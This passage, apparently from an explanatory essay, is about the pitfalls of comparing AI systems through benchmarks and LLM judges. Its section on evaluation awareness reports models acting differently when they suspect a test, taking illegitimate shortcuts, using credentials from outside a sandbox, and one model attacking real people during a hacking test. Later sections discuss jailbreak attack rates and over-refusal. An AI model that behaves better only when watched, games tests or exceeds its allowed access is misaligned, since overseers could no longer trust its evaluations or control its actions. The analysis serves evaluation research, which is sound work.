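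The fix is to write new questions that neither system can have seen. These may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a fall in A's score alone is weak evidence of exposure. A matched reference helps because it faces the same change in difficulty. If A leads the reference by 5 points on the old questions but has no lead on the new ones, the lead probably came from exposure. This assumes that the new questions are not harder for A in particular, for example because they cover a subject in which it is weak.

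In a safety test, prior exposure to the prompts can make a system look better behaved than it is. If a developer trained a model to refuse a published list of dangerous requests, the model could do very well on the list and still answer the same requests when they were reworded. An evaluator who compared it with a model that had never seen the list would be measuring familiarity with the list as well as caution.

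### When a system recognises a test

A system can also recognise a test it has never seen, because the situation looks artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters most in tests of behaviour, where the aim is to predict what a system will do in ordinary use.

In November 2026 Anthropic published results for three of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

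The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much. At these rates, it would take about 60,000 scenarios per model to be statistically significant, or about 30,000 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. The gap between 3.1% and 39% is not due to chance unless the test was tiny, but the models' awareness of being tested makes it uncertain whether the gap would be similar in ordinary use.

Each model's rate in the test equals its rate in ordinary use plus the effect of recognising the test. In the additive score model, that effect is a system-dependent error, and putting both models in the same sandbox does not make it the same for both.

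The effect would be largest if a model never misbehaved when it recognised a test. If the model were also no more likely to recognise the tempting scenarios than the others, its rate of misbehaviour in the scenarios it didn't recognise would be the measured rate divided by their share of the total. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from a separate audit, in which Anthropic inspected the models' internal workings. Awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If those shares applied to the sandbox, the rates without awareness could be as high as 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5. This would reverse the order of the two, but Mythos 5 would still be far worse than either.

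AISI's figure is much higher. In 96% of runs of one of its pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The same calculation with 96% would allow a rate of 77.5% in the scenarios without awareness, about twice Mythos 5's 39%. This is an upper limit and a poor guide to the likely value, because a model can consider that it is being evaluated without believing it or acting on it. The two awareness figures also come from different tests with different definitions. But they show why the comparison needs a measurement of how awareness affects behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic's published assessment gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

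peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a small measurement of this kind with Claude Fable 5.2. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The test gave the model a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

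| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 23 | 46 |

Adding the same line to both models' prompts doubled the gap between their cheating rates. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 on the original prompt and 7.6 times as often with the line added. An evaluator who saw only the results with the added line would conclude that Anthropic had nearly fixed the problem. The original prompt may not show the true gap either, because Fable 5.2 could have treated it as a possible test even without the hint.

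The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative, but other results in the same post support it. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of such temptations, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming task from an ordinary benchmark, which happened to have exploitable flaws. Overall, peralice judges that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, most of its threefold advantage comes from recognising the obvious traps.

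Researchers have also changed models' awareness of evaluation directly. Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced such behaviour. This fits the results for Fable 5.2. If this held for every model, evaluators could at least say that tests understate harm, probably more so for models that recognise tests more often.

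In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the situation in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. Believing that nothing was real seems to have made an attack easier to justify. That cannot be the full explanation, because Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed.

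In the sandbox results, Mythos 5's 39% may be too high as a guide to ordinary use if the model misbehaves more when it takes its surroundings for a simulation. Mythos 5.2's 3.1% may be too low if that model behaves better when it suspects a test. Both errors would widen the gap between the models, but correcting for 5 points of error in each would shrink it only from about 36 points to about 26. Mythos 5.2 would still behave much better, which is the most likely reading on the present evidence, though nobody has measured either effect in the sandbox. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar result. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when the investigators repeated the July situation, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

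Comparing only models that voice suspicion equally often is a poor way to correct for evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Judged by those mentions alone, Opus 4.6 would seem less aware than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

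Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulations of work as a research assistant inside an AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use. For such evaluations, AISI built software that imitates a coding agent in everyday use at an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often with this software than with Petri, the open-source tool it is based on. An evaluator who ran the same pair of models with both tools could see whether the gap between them changed with the realism of the test. If it did, part of the gap measured with the less realistic tool would be due to the test conditions.

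## When the judge errs more on one system than on the other

A test with an answer key shows directly whether a judge's errors cancel, because the key gives each system's true score. Fiedler ran such a test with MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the same questions, and two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged their reasoning. Each judge saw the question and the small model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

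In biology, Gemma 3 got 76.6% of the questions right and Qwen 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 percentage points. Gemma 3 instead trailed by 12.7 points when Mistral Large judged the answers and by 11.5 when Gemma 4 did. Both 95% confidence intervals lay entirely below zero, so an evaluator without the answer key would have confidently picked the wrong model. A preference for the judge's own model family cannot explain this result, since Gemma 4 scored Gemma 3 too low.

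The table shows each judge's errors in percentage points. A gap is Gemma 3's score minus Qwen's.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | Error in Gemma 3's score | Error in Qwen's score | True gap | Judged gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −6.7 | +10.8 | +4.8 | −12.7 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −9.9 | +6.4 | +4.8 | −11.5 |
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +3.8 | +8.7 | +0.3 | −4.6 |
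| Math, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −2.8 | +1.4 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +38.9 | +39.0 | +2.6 | +2.5 |

In biology, the two errors have opposite signs, so they add together when one score is subtracted from the other. Most of the problem comes from the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was poor on both models, at 40% and 35%. The study does not establish why the judges rejected so many of Gemma 3's correct answers. Gemma 3 may often have reached the right answer with thin reasoning, which the judge would reject even though the final answer matched the answer key.

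Qwen and Gemma 3 were practically tied in math, yet both judges gave Qwen a statistically significant lead. Mistral Large scored both models too high, so part of its error canceled. But its error in the gap between them, 4.9 points, was larger than its error in Gemma 3's score.

The law result looks like a perfect isodesmic reaction because two errors of about 39 points almost cancel. Fiedler attributes this to luck, and the formula for yes/no judges shows why. J was about 0.16 on both models, so a judge with equal error rates would have shrunk the true 2.6-point lead to about 0.4 points. But Mistral Large also wrongly accepted slightly more of Gemma 3's incorrect answers than of Qwen's, which happened to bring the measured lead back to nearly its true size.

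Fiedler also tested engineering questions. Across the four subjects and two judges, the judged gap has the wrong sign in five of eight comparisons. In two others it is almost exactly right, but only by luck. In the eighth, the judged lead is 9.3 points and the true lead is 1.2.

### Reusing one calibration for both systems

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can run the yes/no formula backwards to estimate the true rate θ from the judged rate p:

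θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using the results of an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. The judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and it marked 27% of system A's responses as harmful. The correction gives (0.27 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 10%, which is the true rate.

To find the two error rates, the evaluator needs a calibration set, a sample of responses with reliable labels. These labels usually come from people and are expensive, so an evaluator may label only one system's responses and reuse the error rates for the next system. Fiedler simulated this by calibrating on Qwen, treated as the model already in use, and applying its error rates to Gemma 3, the challenger. Fiedler used the answer key in place of human labels on a third of the questions and tested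 on the other two thirds.

When both systems share a calibration, the specificity drops out of the difference:

θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub> = (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) / J

The correction therefore only divides the judged gap by J. If J is between 0 and 1, the gap gets larger but keeps its sign, so a shared calibration cannot fix a comparison that ranks the two systems in the wrong order. In biology, the correction changed Mistral Large's gap from −12.7 points to −33.0.

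A shared calibration can produce an impossible rate in a safety comparison. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.9 on system A and 0.8 on system B, as in the example where the more harmful system looked safer. The judge marks 18% of A's responses as harmful. Correcting A's rate with B's calibration gives (0.18 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or about −3%. Software that rounds negative rates up to zero would report a harmful-response rate of zero for A, although the true rate is 10%.

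*Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects the pass mark instead of the score. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the judged failure rate must stay below (1 − specificity) + J × α. For a limit of 10%, the example judge's pass mark is 27%. If the judge's specificity were 0.9 on a new system and the evaluator kept the 27% mark, the system would pass with a true failure rate of up to 21%.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any correction. In biology, the check clearly flags a problem, with a difference of −0.29 for Mistral Large (confidence interval −0.46 to −0.13). In math, the intervals include zero for both judges, but the shared calibration made the comparison worse.

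Even when J is equal for both systems, the judge's errors may not cancel. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally harmful systems that a judge scores at 46% and 60%, with a J of 0.6 for both. Fiedler's check would not detect the problem, and a shared calibration would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. Evaluators need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Separate labels for each system

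Calibrating the judge separately on each system removes the false assumption that it errs equally on both, but the Rogan–Gladen formula still divides by Youden's J. For Mistral Large judging Gemma 3 in biology, J is 0.09, and its confidence interval includes zero. The corrected gap could then lie anywhere from −63.5 to +52.8 points, a range too wide to show which system is better.

PPI++, an improved form of a technique called prediction-powered inference, avoids the division. It combines the labelled and unlabelled responses of a single system:

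θ = h<sub>labelled</sub> + λ × (p<sub>all</sub> − p<sub>labelled</sub>)

Here h<sub>labelled</sub> is the rate according to the reliable labels, p<sub>labelled</sub> is the judged rate on the same responses, and p<sub>all</sub> is the judged rate on the large unlabelled set. The method sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If λ is 1, the formula becomes:

θ = p<sub>all</sub> + (h<sub>labelled</sub> − p<sub>labelled</sub>)

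This correction has the same form as the chemists' fragment correction. Both apply an approximate method to the whole, then correct the result by adding the accurate method's result on a small part minus the approximate method's result on that part. Suppose a judge marks 18% of 10,000 responses as harmful. People read 500 similar responses and find 10% harmful, while the judge marks 19% of the same 500 as harmful. The corrected rate is 18% + (10% − 19%) = 9%.

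The fragment correction relies on a fragment having the same local errors as the molecule it came from. PPI++ relies on random sampling, so it needs no theory of what causes the judge's errors, but the labelled responses must come from the system under study and represent the rest. PPI++ can also give a poor judge less weight, whereas the fragment correction always gives the low-level method full weight. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the PPI++ estimate comes to depend only on the human labels.

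The next table compares the corrections in percentage points. PPI++ used as many labels in total as the shared calibration, split between the two models. The separate Rogan–Gladen calibrations used twice as many.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Judged gap | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
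| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In biology, PPI++ got the sign right but made Gemma 3's lead about three times too large. Doubling the labels hardly helped, and three of the four confidence intervals missed the true value. The most likely cause is an unlucky split between labelled and test questions. Because J was so low on Gemma 3, PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled questions, and its estimate of 81% suggests that Gemma 3 did about 4 points better on those than on the test questions. PPI++ also overestimated the lead by nearly the same amount with both judges, as one would expect if the error came from the labelled questions they shared. A wrong reference value causes a similar problem in chemistry.

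In math, law and engineering, every PPI++ interval contained the true gap. PPI++ was the most reliable method Fiedler tested, but it lacks the efficiency that made a shared calibration attractive.

### A new version and an old calibration

Developers often compare a new version of a system with its predecessor, which seems a well-matched reference. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested such comparisons on 35 configurations of software-repair agents running on the same basic framework, with 20 pairs of successive versions chosen in advance. Each agent had written patches for the same 250 real software issues, and each project's own tests determined whether a patch worked. Three judges saw only the issue and the patch.

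As judges, GPT-6 Sol typically accepted 40% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66%. Gemini's rate ranged from 7.5% for one agent's patches to 95% for another's. On the same issues, judges accepted failed patches from more capable agents more often. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this excess averaged 0.82. A stronger agent's failures apparently look more like successes. If so, an older and weaker version is a poor match for its successor, even when both come from the same developer.

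Despite this, the judged gaps between versions were off by an average of only 3.8 points. Correcting them with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points, and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Li explains this by splitting the judged gap into two parts:

judged gap = J × true gap + the part caused by unequal error rates

Suppose J is 0.3 on the old version, the new version is truly 4 points better, and unequal error rates add 3 points in its favour. The judged gap is 0.3 × 4 + 3 = 4.2 points, which is almost right. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides this gap by 0.3, which gives an estimated improvement of 14 points.

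Two large errors had nearly offset each other, and the correction removed one while magnifying the other. The same thing happened with the PBE0 functional, which did worse on a partly matched reaction than on an unmatched one. Across Li's comparisons, unequal error rates favoured the newer version by an average of 6.8 points. The shrinking effect of a low J offset about 4 of those points, leaving a net bias of 2.8.

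The raw comparisons were still unreliable for individual releases. In eight of the 60, the judge found a significant improvement where the software tests were inconclusive, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests found. One update changed the true success rate by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but two judges reported significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

A separate test of customer-service agents for an online shop produced a confident reversal. Based on the final state of the shop's database, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The shop's policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o broke it much less often, but the database check doesn't cover the rule. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of the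 Claude conversations that passed the database check, and cited the rule in about a third of those rejections. It never cited the rule when it rejected GPT-4o conversations that had passed.

GPT-6 Sol was arguably following its instructions, since Li's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy. That standard was stricter than the database check, and one agent had a habit that only the stricter standard penalised. An evaluator has to decide which definition of success is right.

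Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the software tests. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample with access to the official fix, it disputed the test results for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted and 49% of the successful patches that most had rejected. But the disputes over failed patches were no more common for stronger agents, so they do not explain why those agents received more false acceptances.

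Li also measured how much a judge helps once an evaluator has reliable labels for both versions. With 80 issues labelled, a comparison that ignored the judge had an average interval width of 14.9 points. Adding the judge's verdicts with PPI++ reduced this only to 14.2, so the judge added little precision on a task this hard to judge.

### When rates of harmful responses can be compared

Most safety comparisons have no answer key or software tests. Chouldechova and colleagues asked when attack success rates support a claim that one AI system is safer than another. They treat each rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, the evaluator must specify the population of requests, the conditions of the attack, and what counts as harm. A comparison is sound only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and the test measures both accurately.

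Comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another breaks the first requirement, even if the records are accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher rate in effect counted a request as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the lower rate used one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. A gap this large could therefore appear even if the two methods were equally effective per response. Correcting the judge's errors would not remove the gap, because it would appear even with a perfect judge.

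The second requirement applies to the prompts as well as the judge. One widely cited study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that, of its ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly violates the policy it was meant to test, seven are borderline and two are clearly acceptable. Giving both systems the same prompts does not solve this problem, because a system that answers the harmless questions looks more dangerous than one that refuses them. The gap between their scores therefore partly measures excessive caution.

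Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case of unequal judge error. Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often misclassified as harmful, an error they rarely made on other models. Claude 2.1 would therefore look more harmful than it was in any comparison that used either judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers measure and report a judge's accuracy separately for each system, which safety studies rarely do.

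A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) showed this for comparisons between prompts. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Follow-up prompts either asked neutrally for a second look or pressed for a confident answer, and an automatic scorer checked for invented facts. Over a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer reached 0.916 out of 1 on F1, a common accuracy measure that ignores the responses a judge correctly clears. But its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6% after one prompt to 33.3% after another.

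These rates come from only 38 and 21 responses, and a statistical test across the prompts could not rule out equal rates. Crayton's direct check is stronger evidence. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed that a confident follow-up prompt increased invented claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. Reference labels from a second language model showed an increase of 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. Since no person checked the labels, the study measures disagreement between models rather than error against the truth, but it shows that a scorer's high overall score does not guarantee that a particular comparison is reliable.

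### What human labels reveal about safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares safety judges with human labels for each system separately. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and applied five attack methods to four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Human raters scored responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. They then measured how often four widely used judges agreed with the raters on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

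Guessing would give 50% accuracy on such a subset, and the judges did little better on average. Accuracy also depended on the model. When the requests kept their original wording, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. In a balanced sample, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so J was about −0.10 on Llama and 0.16 on Gemma. When J is below zero, a more harmful system tends to get a lower score. An evaluator who compared these two models with this judge would learn almost nothing about which was safer.

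The human raters saw only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save labour, since most responses were plain refusals. The study therefore cannot measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed. StrongREJECT had also wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, so the sample is much harder to judge than the full set of responses.

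Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and StrongREJECT flags 40 of them along with 140 harmless ones. A second judge that guesses on these 180 and clears the other 820 would be right about half the time on the study's sample but about 90% of the time overall. It would still flag about 90 responses, giving a harm rate of about 9% instead of 5%. The study's accuracy figure of about 50% therefore does not describe the judge's accuracy in ordinary use, but its warning about inflated harm rates could still hold.

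The paper gives the number of labelled responses as both 6,442 and 6,642. The second figure is probably right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired raters to label another 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, people judged only about a fifth to be harmful.

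The researchers correct reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In their leading example, the attack method with the highest reported rate has the lowest rate after the correction. This method may overcorrect, because the tests count a request as a success if any response to it is flagged, and several flagged responses are more likely than one to include a harmful response. At a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one of five independent flagged responses is harmful is about 71%.

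Precision also depends on how common harm is, so it can differ between two systems even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, raising the share of faulty cases from 1% to 5% increases the strongest judge's precision from 25% to 63%. Multiplying both systems' scores by the same precision would not correct the error in their ratio.

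### Eight graders on the same two systems

Some comparisons remain usable despite unequal errors. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), two systems, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, answered the same 900 adversarial prompts. Eight language models then graded the same set of responses, classifying each as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table gives the share each grader called compliant. The last column is not in the paper but follows from its figures.

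| Grader | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 14.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7 | 17.9 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8 | 18.2 | 6.6 |

The eight graders' estimates of how often Qwen2.5 complied range from 1.0% to 24.8%, but all eight find that it complied more often than Gemma 3. Subtracting Gemma 3's rate from Qwen2.5's reduces the range between graders from 23.8 points to 5.8, which means much of the error is shared by both systems. The largest gap is still about eight times the smallest, so an evaluator could use these results to argue about which system complies more often, but not about how much more.

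Even the direction of the gap is uncertain, because the graders could share a preference. Bin Safi also collected human labels for about 100 responses from each system. By those labels, compliance was nearly equal, at 27.1% for Qwen2.5 and 28.2% for Gemma 3. The standard error on the gap is roughly 10 points, so the human samples are too small to settle its direction.

Low rates in the top rows come mostly from graders that called compliant responses evasive. Llama 3.1 8B marked none of Gemma 3's 900 responses as compliant, yet it agreed with the study's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them. But a grader that called everything a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. A judge that never uses the compliance label has a J of zero for compliance. As a free check, Bin Safi suggests publishing how often each grader used each label.

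The written standard also has to stay fixed. After the first round of grading, a few decisions about borderline cases raised the share of Qwen2.5 responses that Claude Opus 5 counted as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%. If an evaluator graded one system before such decisions and the other after, the change in the standard alone could produce a gap of 16 points.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), whether two models looked about equally vulnerable depended on the judge. The study tested three models on 50 harmful requests with eight attack methods. One judge was a program that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Another was a language model, Qwen3 30B, that also scored how specific and convincing the response was. With one attack method, the success rates were 98% on Vicuna 7B and 100% on Qwen3 8B when the phrase-matching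 program judged, but 64% and 4% when Qwen3 30B judged.

Nguyen and colleagues have no independent labels to show which judge was more accurate in that comparison, but they offer a partial check for another attack method. The phrase-matching program gave that method a success rate of 96.0% across the three models, while the language model gave it 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English. The program had counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

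## When the judge chooses between two answers

In most of the comparisons so far, a judge scored one response at a time and the evaluator subtracted the scores. In many other evaluations, the judge sees two systems' responses to the same prompt and decides which is better. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) calls the first method pointwise and the second pairwise. Evaluators usually summarize pairwise verdicts as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a system's response wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

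In pairwise judging, the judge compares two responses directly, which takes the place of subtracting their scores. The judge's general strictness no longer matters, because a strict judge and a lenient one both have to choose the better response. But anything that differs between the two responses can still affect the verdict. One response always comes first, one is usually longer, and one may come from the judge's own model family.

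### Position

Some judges favour whichever response they read first, and others favour the second. The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, write out the algebra, using verdicts that run from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the judge's preference for response X over response Y, and b its preference for the first slot. The two verdicts are:

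v(X first) = q + b

v(Y first) = −q + b

Half the difference between the verdicts is q, and half their sum is b. The slot preference cancels in the difference whatever its size, like the bathroom scale's 2 kg error, and the evaluator also learns its size, b.

Gondara and colleagues used this to measure the slot preferences of three judges, with 500 comparisons for each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B both favoured the second slot, with b at −0.33, while Nemotron 3 Nano favoured the first, at +0.89. The researchers also showed each judge pairs of identical responses, so that any verdict other than a tie had to come from position. Nemotron's average verdict on these was +0.92, close to its earlier value. DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie on 95.8% and 99.6% of them, so their average verdicts must have been within about 0.08 and 0.01 of zero, respectively. The slot preference of these two judges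 is therefore not constant, since it appears only when the responses differ.

A slot preference that varies from pair to pair still cancels if it is equally strong in both orders. It does not cancel if it depends on which response is in the slot. Let b<sub>X</sub> be the preference for the first slot when X is there, and b<sub>Y</sub> the preference when Y is there. Half the difference between the verdicts is now:

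q + (b<sub>X</sub> − b<sub>Y</sub>) / 2

Suppose X and Y are equally good, and a confident opening sways the judge only when the answer containing it comes first. X opens confidently and Y doesn't, so b<sub>X</sub> is 0.6 and b<sub>Y</sub> is 0. The calculation gives X a lead of 0.3. A judge that really preferred X by 0.3 and had a constant slot preference of 0.3 would return the same two verdicts, so reversing the order cannot reveal the mistake.

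If the judge must name a winner, averaging over both orders also shrinks real preferences. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds the judge's slot preference to the log-odds of winning, and estimates it at 2.4 towards the second slot for DeepSeek-chat. With this bias, a response that would otherwise win 73% of the time wins 20% of the time when it comes first and 97% when it comes second, for an average of 58%. Two equally good responses still average 50% each. The better response therefore stays ahead, but its measured lead is smaller, as with a yes/no judge whose Youden's J is low.

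In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues found a strong slot preference when they used four families of open-weight models from 2024 as both judges and candidates. They collected 9,312 judgments, covering 194 prompts, six pairings of families, two answer orders and four judges. In 55.4% of the pairs, the judge named a different winner when the order changed. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

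Random inconsistency alone cannot explain the highest of these rates. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p, independently each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first slot with probability s would reverse its verdict with probability s<sup>2</sup> + (1 − s)<sup>2</sup>. Gemma's rate of 78.8% would correspond to an s of about 0.88. Awuni and colleagues count a reversed pair as a tie, which stops the slot from favouring either family but leaves them with no information about which response the judge preferred in more than half of the pairs.

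Newer judges often have much less position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers, beyond those that changed when they repeated the question. The figures were 37 and 21 per 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026. But all eight typed decision models they tested, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost far less to run, showed the bias. In one of these, 24 verdicts per 100 changed. Averaging a model's probabilities over both orders removed the bias and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, at twice the cost.

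The same judge can also behave differently on different tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared machine-written summaries in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in one case. Xu and colleagues found almost no position bias in the same model when it compared answers about the Moon. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. If so, reversing the order shrinks a real lead most when the systems are nearly equal, which is when the evaluator most needs to detect it.

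Skipping the reversal can be worse. Gondara and colleagues ran small tournaments in which the response listed first always took the first slot. With four candidates, each would win 25% of the time by chance. With Nemotron as the judge, the first-listed response won 67.5% of the tournaments, and with DeepSeek, the last-listed response won 44.6%.

Reversing the order of the answers does not remove a judge's preferences for their content. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. Most judges leaned towards the English answer, whether or not it was correct, even when the results were averaged over both orders.

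### Length and style

The best-studied preference of this kind is for longer responses. Its effect cancels if both systems write equally long responses, but they rarely do. In 2024 it was distorting AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each system's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports win rates for the same systems when told to be concise and when told to give as much detail as possible. The rows marked "original" show how much this instruction alone changed the win rates.

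| System | Win rate | Concise (%) | Standard (%) | Verbose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

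The length-controlled rows are estimates of what the win rates would have been if each system's responses had been as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = quality gap + φ × length gap + instruction term

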